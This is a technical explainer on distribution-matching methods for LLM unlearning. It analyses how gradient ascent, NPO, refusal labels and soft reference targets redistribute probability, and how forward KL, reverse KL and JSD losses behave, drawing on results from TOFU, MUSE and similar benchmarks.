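# Distribution-Matching Unlearning: Training a Model Toward a Reference Output Distribution

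## Why token labels are a coarse target

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of particular training data, or of a body of knowledge, from a trained model. *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025), a survey of unlearning for large language models, cites as motivation Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and lawsuits such as the one the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft over its articles. Developers also try to use unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological weapons or hacking.

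The forget set is the data to remove, and the retain set is the data on which behaviour should stay the same. The original model is the model before unlearning. A clean solution is to discard the forget set and train again from scratch, which produces a retrained model that was never trained on the forget set. But retraining a large language model for every request is far too expensive, so practical methods briefly train the original model further, with the aim of bringing it close to the retrained one.

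"Near" needs a definition. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the possible next token. It does this by computing a raw score for each token, the logit $z_i$, and passing the scores through the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A model's next-token probabilities always sum to one, so lowering one must raise others, which causes most of the problems described below. Ren and colleagues define unlearning as finding the distribution $p$ that minimizes $D(p, p^*)$, where $p^*$ is the retrained model's output distribution and $D$ is a measure of distance. The target is therefore a whole distribution, but the most common training signals are based on one token at a time.

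### Suppressing a token, or replacing it

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. Ordinary training lowers the loss $-\log p$ on the token that came next in the text. Gradient ascent runs the same computation on the forget set with the sign reversed, so each step makes that token less likely. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) chose it for *Large Language Model Unlearning*, one of the first studies to apply it to language models, because it needs only examples of bad output, with no good answers to replace them. The method therefore doesn't specify what the model should output instead, and Yao and colleagues explicitly count nonsense as a success in their setting, as long as it isn't harmful.

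The alternative is to train as usual, but on a replacement answer. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, pair each question in the forget set with one of 100 variants of "I do not know the answer". Yao and colleagues add a loss on harmful prompts paired with random, unrelated replies. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ReLearn*, have a language model write replacement answers that stay on topic but are deliberately vague. For example, a question about how to contact someone gets a reply about "conventional electronic communication channels" instead of an email address.

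All of these methods train on token labels, which specify one token at each position for the model to produce or suppress. Ren and colleagues classify the methods by intention. They class gradient ascent as an attempt to actually remove knowledge, and training on refusals or wrong answers as suppression, which changes the output but leaves the knowledge in place. However, we can infer little about a method's result from its intention.

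### Where the probability goes

Let $k$ be the true token at some position in the forget set. The derivative of its log-probability with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_j} = \mathbf{1}[j = k] - p_j$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[j=k]$ equals 1 for the true token and 0 for every other. Gradient ascent moves the logits in the opposite direction, with some step size $\eta$:

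$$\Delta z_k = -\eta\,(1 - p_k), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\, p_j \quad \text{for } j \neq k$$

Each step lowers the true token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its token's current probability. For any two of these other tokens, the step multiplies the probability ratio $p_j / p_i$ by $e^{\eta (p_j - p_i)}$, so the most likely one extends its lead over the rest, and does so faster as the lead grows. The freed probability therefore goes mostly to the runner-up, the token the model would have picked if the true one had been unavailable. When the true token begins a sensitive answer, the runner-up may well begin a paraphrase of the same answer.

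Gradient ascent also pushes hardest when the secret is nearly gone, because the factor $1 - p_k$ is small while the model is confident in the secret and approaches its maximum as $p_k$ falls to zero. The push never stops, because $\log p_k$ has no lower bound. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) criticises training on negative examples in general because the objective is unbounded below and specifies no learning target. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that reversing the sign removes the convergence guarantees of minimising a well-defined loss.

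Negative preference optimization (NPO), a popular refinement, repairs part of this. Its loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_{\text{orig}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model in training, $p_{\text{orig}}$ the original model and $\beta$ a constant. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent update times a weight that equals 1 at the start and shrinks to 0 as the model's probability for the answer falls below the original's. The loss now has a floor, and the push dies away. Its direction hasn't changed, though. Within a single answer, NPO distributes the freed probability by the same rule as gradient ascent, only with smaller and smaller steps.

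The derivation simplifies by treating the logits at one position as free parameters. A real network computes them from weights shared across all positions, so an update on one sentence also changes the logits in others. *Understanding Negative Learning* also cautions against extrapolating from a single update to a full training run, particularly when another loss term acts at the same time, so the effect of a full run has to be tested experimentally.

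### What the experiments found

Most unlearning experiments use one of a few benchmarks. Several of these benchmarks score text with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the output in the same order.

- TOFU consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10%. Its "forget quality" rests on the truth ratio, the average probability of several wrong answers divided by that of a paraphrased right answer. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models, and the p-value is the score. A value above 0.05 means the test can't tell the two models apart.
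- For MUSE, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, took BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books as forget sets. The benchmark has six criteria, among them verbatim recall, factual recall, and whether an outsider can detect that the forget set was in the training data.
- *RWKU* (2024) targets knowledge of 200 famous people, with 13,131 probes of what the model should forget (fill-in-the-blank, question-answer and adversarial) and 11,379 probes of neighbouring knowledge it should keep. As *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) explains, good unlearning means low ROUGE-L on the forget probes and high ROUGE-L on the neighbours.
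- WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, chiefly in biology and cybersecurity. Accuracy of 0.25 is what random guessing earns, so that is the goal. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, usually accompanies it as the check on general ability.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct measurement of where the probability goes. On the 10% split of TOFU, Li and colleagues sampled a range of answers from the original model and sorted them by likelihood into a top fifth, a middle band and a bottom band. A language model judge rated how close each answer was in meaning to the one to be forgotten, and the most likely answers were the closest. Li and colleagues then tracked the log-probability of each band during training. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the top fifth rose at first while the target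 answer fell. They call this the "squeezing effect", a name borrowed from Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland's work on fine-tuning. The top fifth later collapsed under gradient ascent as the model broke down, but it stayed up under NPO.

In one of their examples, the original model is asked which language a fictitious author writes in, and it answers that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model still gave the fact, answering "She mainly writes in English," even though the probability of the exact original sentence had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06 and the ROUGE-L score from 1.00 to 0.20, which would suggest forgetting. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about another author's parents by repeating the word "always" until it reached the length limit, and this output got a perfect score of 0.00 on every forgetting metric.

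Xu and colleagues describe the same effect at the level of single tokens and call it the "probability seesaw effect". They examined the five most likely next tokens on KnowUnDo, a benchmark of questions about private information. In Llama 2, whose original distribution had several peaks, the token that was originally second most likely became the most likely after NPO. After gradient ascent, the probability was scattered over random tokens. Xu and colleagues interpret these results as two stages of one process, in which the second most likely token rises to the top and further training then lowers its probability too. This is plausible, but it combines snapshots of two different models, and the evidence is a handful of displayed examples. The curves from Li and colleagues follow a single run over time, so they better support the first stage. In Gemma, where nearly all the probability was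 on one token, Xu and colleagues found that it spread across random tokens immediately. The update rule predicts roughly this for the early steps, because when all the remaining tokens start with tiny probabilities, none gains much advantage over the others.

By the scatter stage, the model's text is no longer fluent. On KnowUnDo, GPT-4o rated the fluency of Llama 2's answers at 4.90 out of 5 before unlearning and 1.01 after gradient ascent, even with a loss term protecting the retain set.

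Yao and colleagues saw a similar result two years earlier with OPT-1.3B, a small open model. After about 200 batches of gradient ascent, the loss on the harmful answers had risen above 60, but the model still gave harmful replies. These stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when the model produced whitespace for harmful prompts and nonsense for ordinary ones. Before then, the missing probability had probably moved to other harmful wordings, although this can't be confirmed from a loss curve.

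The right probability for a forgotten token is a specific value, usually small, and a method that only lowers the probability can't aim for it. On the news portion of MUSE, the retrained model scores 20.8 out of 100 for verbatim recall and 33.1 for factual recall, because some of the words in a news story are guessable. Gradient ascent scores 0 on both, and also 0 on the retain set, where the retrained model scores 55.0. Lee and colleagues point out that if a model assigns a passage a far lower probability than comparable text it has never seen, an outsider can infer that someone made it forget that passage.

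### A target for every probability

Suppose someone supplies a complete reference distribution $q$ for the next token, with a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. A standard way to train $p$ toward it is to minimise the forward KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. (Other divergences have different gradients, and "How the divergences behave" takes them up.) Only the $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$ part depends on the model. Applying the derivative from before to each term gives

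$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}{\partial z_j} = p_j - q_j$$

Each gradient step adjusts every token's logit in proportion to the error in that token's probability, lowering the logit if the token is too likely and raising it if the token is too unlikely. The gradient reaches zero when every probability matches its target, which gives training a stopping point that gradient ascent lacks.

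Training on an ordinary label is a special case of matching a reference distribution. If $q_y = 1$ for the labelled token $y$ and $q_i = 0$ for all others, the forward KL reduces to $-\log p_y$, the usual training loss. A replacement label is therefore a one-hot reference distribution. It fixes as many probabilities as a soft reference does, but it fixes nearly all of them at zero, which is a poor target for most of the words that could reasonably come next. Gradient ascent on a label is worse because it lowers that label's probability without setting a final value for any probability.

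For example, suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with original probabilities (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05). The first token is the secret, and the fourth is the opening word of a refusal. The soft reference lowers the secret's probability to 0.04 and divides the rest among the other three tokens in their original proportions, which gives (0.04, 0.48, 0.24, 0.24). With free logits and a step size of 1, the three kinds of training do the following:

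| Training signal | First change in the four logits | Where training leads |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the secret | −0.20, +0.10, +0.05, +0.05 | (0.005, 0.886, 0.054, 0.054) after eight steps, with no stopping point |
| Refusal label | −0.80, −0.10, −0.05, +0.95 | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Soft reference | −0.76, +0.38, +0.19, +0.19 | (0.04, 0.48, 0.24, 0.24) |

Gradient ascent removes the secret, but after eight steps the runner-up token has taken about 99% of the probability the secret lost, while the third and fourth tokens are back almost exactly where they began. The model now gives the runner-up a higher probability than it ever gave the secret. That probability is oddly high even if the runner-up is harmless, and if the runner-up is the secret in other words, very little has changed.

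The refusal label also trains the model toward certainty, this time in a token somebody chose. This pushes the probabilities of two harmless tokens toward zero along with that of the secret. Maini and colleagues also point out that when a model declines to answer, an evaluator can't easily tell whether the information is gone or the refusal is hiding it.

The soft reference removes most of the secret's probability and keeps the other tokens in the same proportions to each other. It is also easy to change. If the second token turns out to be a paraphrase of the secret, the reference can be set to (0.04, 0.04, 0.46, 0.46). The first change in the logits is then −0.76, −0.06, +0.41, +0.41, which lowers both tokens that leak the secret. Gradient ascent on the first token can't do this with any step size or stopping time, because its update always raises the second.

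Li and colleagues address the same weakness but still use gradient ascent. Their token-level method, BS-T, replaces the one-hot label with a mixture of that label and the model's own top few predictions, then pushes the whole mixture down. (Their theorem gives the gradient-ascent residual the sign of ordinary training, but the relation they derive between the two methods holds with the sign used here.) A second version, BS-S, samples whole answers that the model considers likely and adds them to the forget set. In their runs, the most likely band of answers no longer rose. On the 10% TOFU split with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, BS-S scored 0.61 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, compared with 0.58 for NPO and 0.64 for the retrained model. This modest gain suggests that the squeezing effect caused some of the damage. BS-T spreads the pressure over more tokens, but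 its loss still has no lower bound, which shows that extra detail about the distribution isn't enough to give training an endpoint.

Token labels can still work well, and ReLearn is the best example. It trains only on labels for the forget set, yet on TOFU its model's answers to forget-set questions scored 4.76 for fluency. The model also kept 98% of the retain-set knowledge by the paper's own measure, though the retain-set loss includes a term that matches the original model's full distribution. Gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set scored 1.03 and kept 22%. Labels may have worked partly because they average out. If a training set contains many different answers to the same question, the gradients average to $p - \bar{q}$, where $\bar{q}$ is the frequency of each token among those answers. Enough varied replacement answers therefore amount to a soft reference. TOFU's 100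 phrasings of "I do not know" work the same way, but they cover a narrower range of answers.

Varied labels don't guarantee a good result, however. The random replies that Yao and colleagues added to gradient ascent also average to a soft distribution, but their effect on the answers to harmful prompts was erratic. The share of distinct tokens in the output rose from 0.118 to 0.832 on OPT-1.3B and fell from 0.953 to 0.240 on Llama 2. A full reference distribution provides at every position the soft target that sampled labels only approach slowly, but a badly chosen reference will train the model toward the wrong outputs just as efficiently. The argument from gradients shows that the target is reachable and adjustable, but it doesn't show that the target is a good one.

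### The loss on the retain set

Almost no method trains on the forget set alone. The usual loss has two parts,

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

with a constant $\lambda$ that sets how much weight the retain set gets. There are two common choices for the retain term. One is ordinary training on the retain set's text, which together with gradient ascent makes the method known as gradient difference. The other is a KL divergence that holds the model's whole next-token distribution close to the original model's.

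Yao and colleagues first tried ordinary training, but it did not preserve normal behaviour well. Matching the original model's distribution worked best. They used forward KL, with the original model as the reference, reasoning that it makes the new model cover everything the original would have produced. Maini and colleagues use the same direction. Xu and colleagues use reverse KL, which puts the model being trained first, and the survey by Ren and colleagues gives the formula in that direction too. Papers often call both directions "KL", so readers need to check which one is meant.

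On the news portion of MUSE, gradient ascent alone reduced retain-set knowledge to 0. Adding ordinary training on the retain set raised it to 27.3, and adding the KL term raised it to 44.8, compared with 55.0 for the retrained model. But the KL term also limited forgetting, leaving factual recall on the forget set at 50.2, well above the retrained model's 33.1, whereas ordinary retain training gave 31.0. Li and colleagues report similar damage on WMDP, where gradient difference cut accuracy on the biology questions from 0.64 to 0.27, close to guessing, and lowered MMLU from 0.58 to 0.43. A retain term can limit the damage from a crude forget loss, but it applies to different text and doesn't control which token gains the probability taken from the secret.

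Many unlearning methods have therefore matched full distributions on the retain set for years. The original model already behaves as it should on that data, so one forward pass gives the reference probabilities. On the forget set, the original model's behavior is what training has to change. The ideal reference there is a model retrained without the forget set, but researchers can train one only in small experiments, so a method that matches distributions on the forget set usually has to construct the reference from something else.

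## How the divergences behave

Besides a reference distribution, a method needs a loss that measures how far the model's distribution is from it. The usual losses are all zero only when the two distributions are equal. They differ in how strongly they change each token's probability during training, and in the approximation they produce when the model can't match the reference exactly.

### Definitions

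Let $p$ be the model's distribution and $q$ the reference. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, weights the log ratio of the two by the reference's probabilities. Reverse KL puts the model first and uses the model's probabilities as weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$:

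$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

Each $m_i$ is at least half of $p_i$ and half of $q_i$, so neither log ratio can exceed $\log 2$. The JSD is therefore at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural).

All three belong to the family of f-divergences,

$$D_f(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i q_i\, f\!\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right)$$

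where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f$, the generator, chooses the divergence:

| Divergence | Generator $f(t)$ | Upper limit | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | $-\log t$ | none | no |
| Reverse KL | $t \log t$ | none | no |
| JSD | $\tfrac12\left[t\log\frac{2t}{t+1} + \log\frac{2}{t+1}\right]$ | $\log 2$ | yes |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ | 1 | yes |
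| Chi-squared | $(t-1)^2$ | none | no |
| Squared Hellinger | $(1-\sqrt t)^2$ | 2 | yes |

The JSD generator comes from *Transport f divergences* (2025) and the others from *Symmetry Guarantees Statistic Recovery in Variational Inference* (2026). Conventions differ between papers, so it helps to check them before copying a generator into code. *On power chi expansions of f-divergences* (2019) inverts the probability ratio, which swaps the generators of the two KLs, and *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2025) omits the JSD's factor of one half, which doubles the loss. Some unlearning methods, such as FLAT, estimate an f-divergence from samples using its variational form instead of summing over the vocabulary.

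The generator shows where a divergence grows without bound. When the ratio $t$ is near 0, the model has almost excluded a token the reference allows, and the forward KL generator, $-\log t$, goes to infinity. When $t$ is large, the model still gives probability to a token the reference has almost excluded. Reverse KL adds $\log t$ for each unit of that probability, so it grows without bound as the reference's probability goes to zero.

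A softmax never outputs an exact zero, but a reference made by hand may well contain some. Forward KL stays finite with such a reference, while reverse KL is infinite if the reference gives any token zero probability, so reverse KL can't be used with a one-hot refusal. JensUn, a method that trains toward a fixed refusal, uses the JSD, which stays finite. If every entry of the reference is positive, reverse KL can't exceed $\log(1/\min_i q_i)$, as *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) notes. For a reference whose smallest entry is 0.01, this bound is about 4.61 nats.

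### The push on each token

One calculation gives the logit gradient for the whole family. The derivative of $D_f$ with respect to $p_i$ is $f'(p_i/q_i)$, and the derivative of the softmax is $\partial p_i/\partial z_j = p_i(\mathbf 1[i=j] - p_j)$. The chain rule combines them into

$$\frac{\partial D_f}{\partial z_j} = p_j\left[f'\!\left(\frac{p_j}{q_j}\right) - \sum_i p_i\, f'\!\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i}\right)\right]$$

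The bracket compares the token's own value of $f'$ with the average over the model's distribution. Training lowers the logit of a token above that average and raises the logit of a token below it. Putting in the forward-KL generator gives the familiar $p_j - q_j$. The other two gradients are

$$\text{reverse KL:}\quad p_j\left[\log\frac{p_j}{q_j} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

$$\text{JSD:}\quad \tfrac12\, p_j\left[\log\frac{p_j}{m_j} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)\right]$$

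Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, derive both KL gradients in the same way. *Hybrid Policy Distillation for LLMs* (2026) gives an equivalent of the JSD gradient, but its derivation wrongly treats half of the JSD as independent of the trained model and drops it. That half depends on the model through the midpoint, but the result is still right because the two halves' contributions through the midpoint cancel.

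The factor $p_j$ in front of the bracket explains most of the behaviour described below. It cancels for forward KL, because $f'$ is $-q_j/p_j$. It remains for reverse KL and the JSD, so a token to which the model assigns almost no probability gets almost no gradient, however much the reference favours it.

In this example, the vocabulary has four tokens, the first of which is the secret, and the reference distribution is $q = (0.01, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33)$. The table gives the gradient on one token's logit in four states of the model. A positive gradient means that training lowers that logit.

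| State of the model | $p$ | Token | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret likely | (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05) | secret | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Secret nearly unlearned | (0.10, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30) | secret | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Secret memorised | (0.997, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001) | secret | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Harmless token lost | (0.01, 0.001, 0.4945, 0.4945) | second | −0.33 | −0.006 | −0.003 |

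Forward KL is 1.60 nats in the first state and 0.07 in the second. Reverse KL is 3.20 and 0.14, and the JSD is 0.40 and 0.02.

The first two rows fit the usual description of reverse KL as the loss that pushes hardest against probability the model still gives to outputs the reference almost never produces. When the secret's probability is down to 0.10, reverse KL still pushes more than twice as hard as forward KL. This is useful for unlearning, since a secret at that probability will still come out in about one sample in ten.

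The third row breaks the pattern because reverse KL pushes about thirty times more weakly than forward KL when the model is almost certain of the secret. Reverse KL is then 4.57 nats, so close to its ceiling of 4.61 that the loss is nearly flat. The JSD is also nearly flat, at 0.65 of a possible 0.69. If the other three tokens share the remaining probability equally, reverse KL pushes harder than forward KL while the secret's probability is between 0.01 and about 0.84, and forward KL pushes harder above that. Memorised text usually has a probability above 0.84, like the TOFU answer that started at 0.98 in the example from Li, Wang and colleagues.

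The JSD is the weakest in every row, partly because of its scale. *Transport f divergences* shows that near $p = q$, any f-divergence with a smooth generator is approximately $f''(1)/2$ times the chi-squared divergence. Since $f''(1)$ is 1 for both KLs and 1/4 for the JSD, the JSD's gradient close to the target is a quarter of theirs, and multiplying the loss by four corrects this. If there were only one loss, Adam, the usual optimiser, would remove much of the difference anyway, because it rescales gradients. With a retain loss as well, the factor changes the balance between the two losses, so a weight $\lambda$ tuned for KL will be wrong for the JSD. The flatness in the third row affects only some positions, so no constant can correct it.

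These formulas assume that the loss covers the whole vocabulary. To save memory, many distillation methods use only the $k$ most likely tokens. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) distinguishes two ways of handling the rest: rescaling both distributions so that the chosen tokens' probabilities sum to one, or keeping the leftover probability as one extra entry. The choice matters little in ordinary distillation, but in unlearning it could be a serious mistake to use the reference's top tokens and then rescale. A good reference gives the secret very little probability, so the secret would probably not be among the chosen tokens, and the loss would not penalize whatever probability the model still gives it. Keeping the extra entry, or choosing the model's own top tokens, avoids this.

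### Covering and seeking

If a model can match the reference exactly, the choice of divergence affects only the path training takes. *SelecTKD* (2025) shows that forward and reverse KL have the same fixed point, $p = q$. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues, however, that this equivalence requires a student (the model being trained) with enough capacity and an optimiser that finds the global optimum, and that large language models rarely meet either condition. Zucchet and Linderman add that even the path is nearly the same when the student starts close to the teacher (the model that supplies the reference).

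The choice of divergence matters at both the start and the end of unlearning. At the start, the model's outputs on the forget set are far from the reference, because the original model assigns high probability to the secret and the reference doesn't. At the end, they seldom match the reference exactly, because training is short and the same weights must also work for the retain set.

The standard account of how the two divergences differ goes back to Tom Minka's 2005 work, which *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) cites. Forward KL is mode-covering. It heavily penalizes the model for leaving out any token that the reference allows, so a model that can't match the whole reference distribution spreads its probability over all of the reference's likely outputs and some of the unlikely ones between them. Reverse KL is mode-seeking. It penalizes the model for placing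 probability where the reference has little, but barely penalizes omissions, so the model can do well by concentrating on one group of likely outputs and ignoring the others.

An extreme case shows what this means for a secret. Suppose the model can't distinguish a forget-set context from a retain-set context and must give the same distribution in both. The forget reference is (0.01, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33) as before. In the retain context the first token is simply the right answer, and the reference is the original model's (0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05). With equal weights on the two losses, the best compromise under forward KL is the ordinary average of the two references, and under reverse KL it is their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one:

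$$\text{forward: } (0.41, 0.22, 0.19, 0.19), \qquad \text{reverse: } (0.17, 0.34, 0.24, 0.24)$$

A token keeps substantial probability under forward KL if either reference supports it, but under reverse KL only if both do. Reverse KL leaves the secret at 17%, compared with 41% under forward KL, but it also cuts the right answer in the retain context from 80% to 17%. A real model can usually distinguish the contexts to some degree, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, especially for neighbouring knowledge that shares names and phrasing with the forget set.

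Piskorz and colleagues found a clear case of mode-seeking. Their teacher was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model instructed to reason only in Spanish, and their student was a smaller Qwen model that answered in English. When trained with reverse KL on its own text, the student mostly kept answering in English. The three other combinations of KL direction and text source moved it almost entirely to Spanish. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the teacher, given a partial English answer, still assigns substantial probability to English continuations, so reverse KL is low as long as the student keeps producing them. The same effect could occur in unlearning, where it could help or hurt. If the reference allows both a refusal and a vague answer, a student trained with reverse KL may learn only the one to which it already gives more probability.

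### Why the retain term used forward KL

Yao and colleagues chose forward KL for their 2023 retain loss because they wanted this covering behaviour. They associated reverse KL with methods that train on a model's own samples, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their choice makes sense given the gradients.

At the first step the model is the original model, so the retain loss is zero in either direction and has no gradient. While the model stays close to the original, the two directions give almost equal gradients. They differ clearly only after the forget loss has damaged the model, and gradient ascent can damage it a great deal. In the last row of the table, for example, a harmless token's probability should be 0.33 but has fallen to 0.001. Forward KL pushes it back up with a gradient of 0.33, about fifty times the 0.006 from reverse KL.

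As the model's probability for a token approaches zero, the forward-KL gradient on that token tends to $-q_j$ and the reverse-KL gradient tends to zero, which is why *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* pairs the two losses. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) reasonably cautions that this limit concerns the speed of learning within a finite budget, and that the token may still recover through updates made in other contexts. But speed matters a lot in unlearning because the runs are short.

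### How stable the gradients are

The forward-KL loss has no upper limit, but its gradient does: every component $p_j - q_j$ lies between −1 and 1. For reverse KL no such bound holds across all references. Piskorz and colleagues prove this with a vocabulary of two tokens, a student at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and a teacher at $(\delta, 1-\delta)$. The reverse-KL gradient on the first token is

$$\tfrac14 \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}$$

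which grows without limit as $\delta$ shrinks. The growth is slow, however. A teacher probability of one in a million gives a gradient of 3.45, and one in a trillion gives 6.9, where forward KL would give 0.5 for both.

Their theorems concern how the expected update changes with the training text. If two sources of text produce similar completions, their expected forward-KL updates are also similar, and the constant in this bound depends only on how strongly the logits respond to the weights. For reverse KL, no single constant works for every student and teacher, because a rare passage on which the two disagree strongly can dominate the update. A bound does hold if the log ratios $\log(p_j/q_j)$ at each position all lie within a fixed range.

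In distillation for capability, the ratio may stay within such a range, since a teacher and student from the same family agree on most tokens. An unlearning reference is designed to give almost no probability to a token to which the model assigns high probability, which makes the ratio large. This is a good reason to set a minimum on the reference's probabilities when using reverse KL. The minimum limits the ratio directly, while clipping the gradient limits only the size of the step.

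The experiments from Piskorz and colleagues fit the theory. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, using two learning rates and text written by either the teacher or the student. Mean accuracy under forward KL stayed between 71% and 73% in every combination, while under reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%. Turning off gradient clipping made reverse KL much worse, but forward KL still worked.

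The source of the text made a large difference to reverse KL. On the medical task at the lower learning rate, it reached 69.3% with text from the student and 5.7% with text from the teacher, although the teacher-text result varied a lot between random seeds. Forward KL reached 67.0% and 68.2% respectively. The reason is again the factor $p_j$, which leaves little gradient on tokens that the student would rarely write. Most unlearning methods train on a fixed forget set. A model that has memorised this text would write something similar at first, but its output becomes steadily less like the text as unlearning succeeds, so reverse KL may become less effective in the later stages.

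In a separate experiment on models that handle images as well as text, *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer* (2026) similarly reports that reverse KL gave much larger gradients early in training, after which the model's reward quickly fell. Forward KL was steadier but improved the reward less, and the method uses the JSD instead. None of these experiments removed knowledge from a model, so they are indirect evidence for unlearning.

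### What happens to entropy

Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, measures how spread out a distribution is. Zucchet and Linderman prove an exact result about it for forward KL. Suppose training has converged, and consider multiplying all the weights of the model's final layer by a common factor, which scales every logit. At an optimum this can't change the loss to first order, so on average over the training contexts

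$$\sum_j (p_j - q_j)\, z_j = 0$$

Since $\log p_j$ is $z_j$ minus a constant that is the same for every token, the average of $\log p_j$ comes out the same whether $p$ or $q$ supplies the weights. Rearranged, this says that, on average over contexts,

$$H(p) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

A student that fails to match its teacher under forward KL ends up with higher entropy than the teacher, by exactly the divergence that remains. In the two contexts above, the references have an average entropy of 0.93 nats and the remaining divergence is 0.40, so the compromise between them has an entropy of 1.33. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that models trained this way tend to leak probability onto tokens the data doesn't support, which in unlearning could include the secret.

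Reverse KL has no such identity for entropy. It contains two opposing terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = -\sum_j p_j \log q_j - H(p)$$

Minimising the first term concentrates the model on outputs that are likely under the reference, and minimising the second spreads it out. In the toy model that Zucchet and Linderman studied, the first effect usually dominated and the student's entropy fell below the teacher's, but when the teacher's distributions became too hard to fit, the student's entropy jumped above the teacher's. Reverse KL also gives the higher entropy in the two-context compromise, at 1.36 nats, slightly more than under forward KL. In Zucchet and Linderman's experiments with real language models, reverse KL never raised the average entropy. It lowered entropy whether the teacher or the student had generated the text, and the choice of divergence affected entropy two to three times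 as much as the choice of text.

Changing the balance of the two terms changes the target. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, give the first term a weight $\lambda_t$ and the entropy term $1-\lambda_t$, which makes the optimum proportional to $q_j^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha = \lambda_t/(1-\lambda_t)$. They vary the weight from token to token so that the student follows the teacher more closely when the teacher is confident than when it is uncertain. This needs care in unlearning because the weight also changes the target probability of the secret. With the four-token reference used here, a weight of 1/3 raises that probability from 1% to 5.5%, and a weight of 2/3 lowers it to 0.03%.

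Low entropy is a particular risk when the teacher is a version of the student, as in several unlearning methods that prompt a copy of the model. In Zucchet and Linderman's self-distillation runs, where the teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student with extra feedback in its prompt, reverse KL made entropy collapse. Each loss of variety in the student carried over to the next teacher. A frozen teacher breaks this loop, though a student trained with reverse KL may still give a narrower range of answers than its teacher.

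### The two directions in unlearning

RKLD, an unlearning method named after reverse KL, compares the two directions of KL using a reference built from two models. *LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison. Its teacher is a frozen copy of the model with an instruction to refuse in its prompt. The student, which doesn't get the instruction, writes its own answers to the forget-set questions, and training moves its distribution at every token toward the teacher's.

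On the 1% split of TOFU, the direction of the KL divergence made little difference when the teacher was strong. ROUGE-L overlap with the answers to be forgotten was 0.003 in both directions for both Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-8B. Forget quality was higher under reverse KL for Llama (0.014 against 0.007) and under forward KL for Qwen (0.165 against 0.097), so neither direction was consistently better.

This changed with a weak teacher, which Pang and colleagues define as one that steers away from the secret only at the first few tokens and continues the answer once it has begun to state the fact. With such a teacher, forward KL brought the overlap down to 0.04 for Llama and 0.003 for Qwen, while reverse KL left it at 0.74 and 0.55. They attribute the gap to forward KL's gradient, which lets the student learn even when only a few positions carry a signal. This matches the memorised state in the table,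 because the student puts nearly all its probability on one next word at the start of a memorised answer, and reverse KL is nearly flat there. Their check supports the explanation for only one of the two models. When they trained on the first token alone, forward KL did much better than reverse KL for Llama (0.45 against 0.92) but not for Qwen (0.29 against 0.27).

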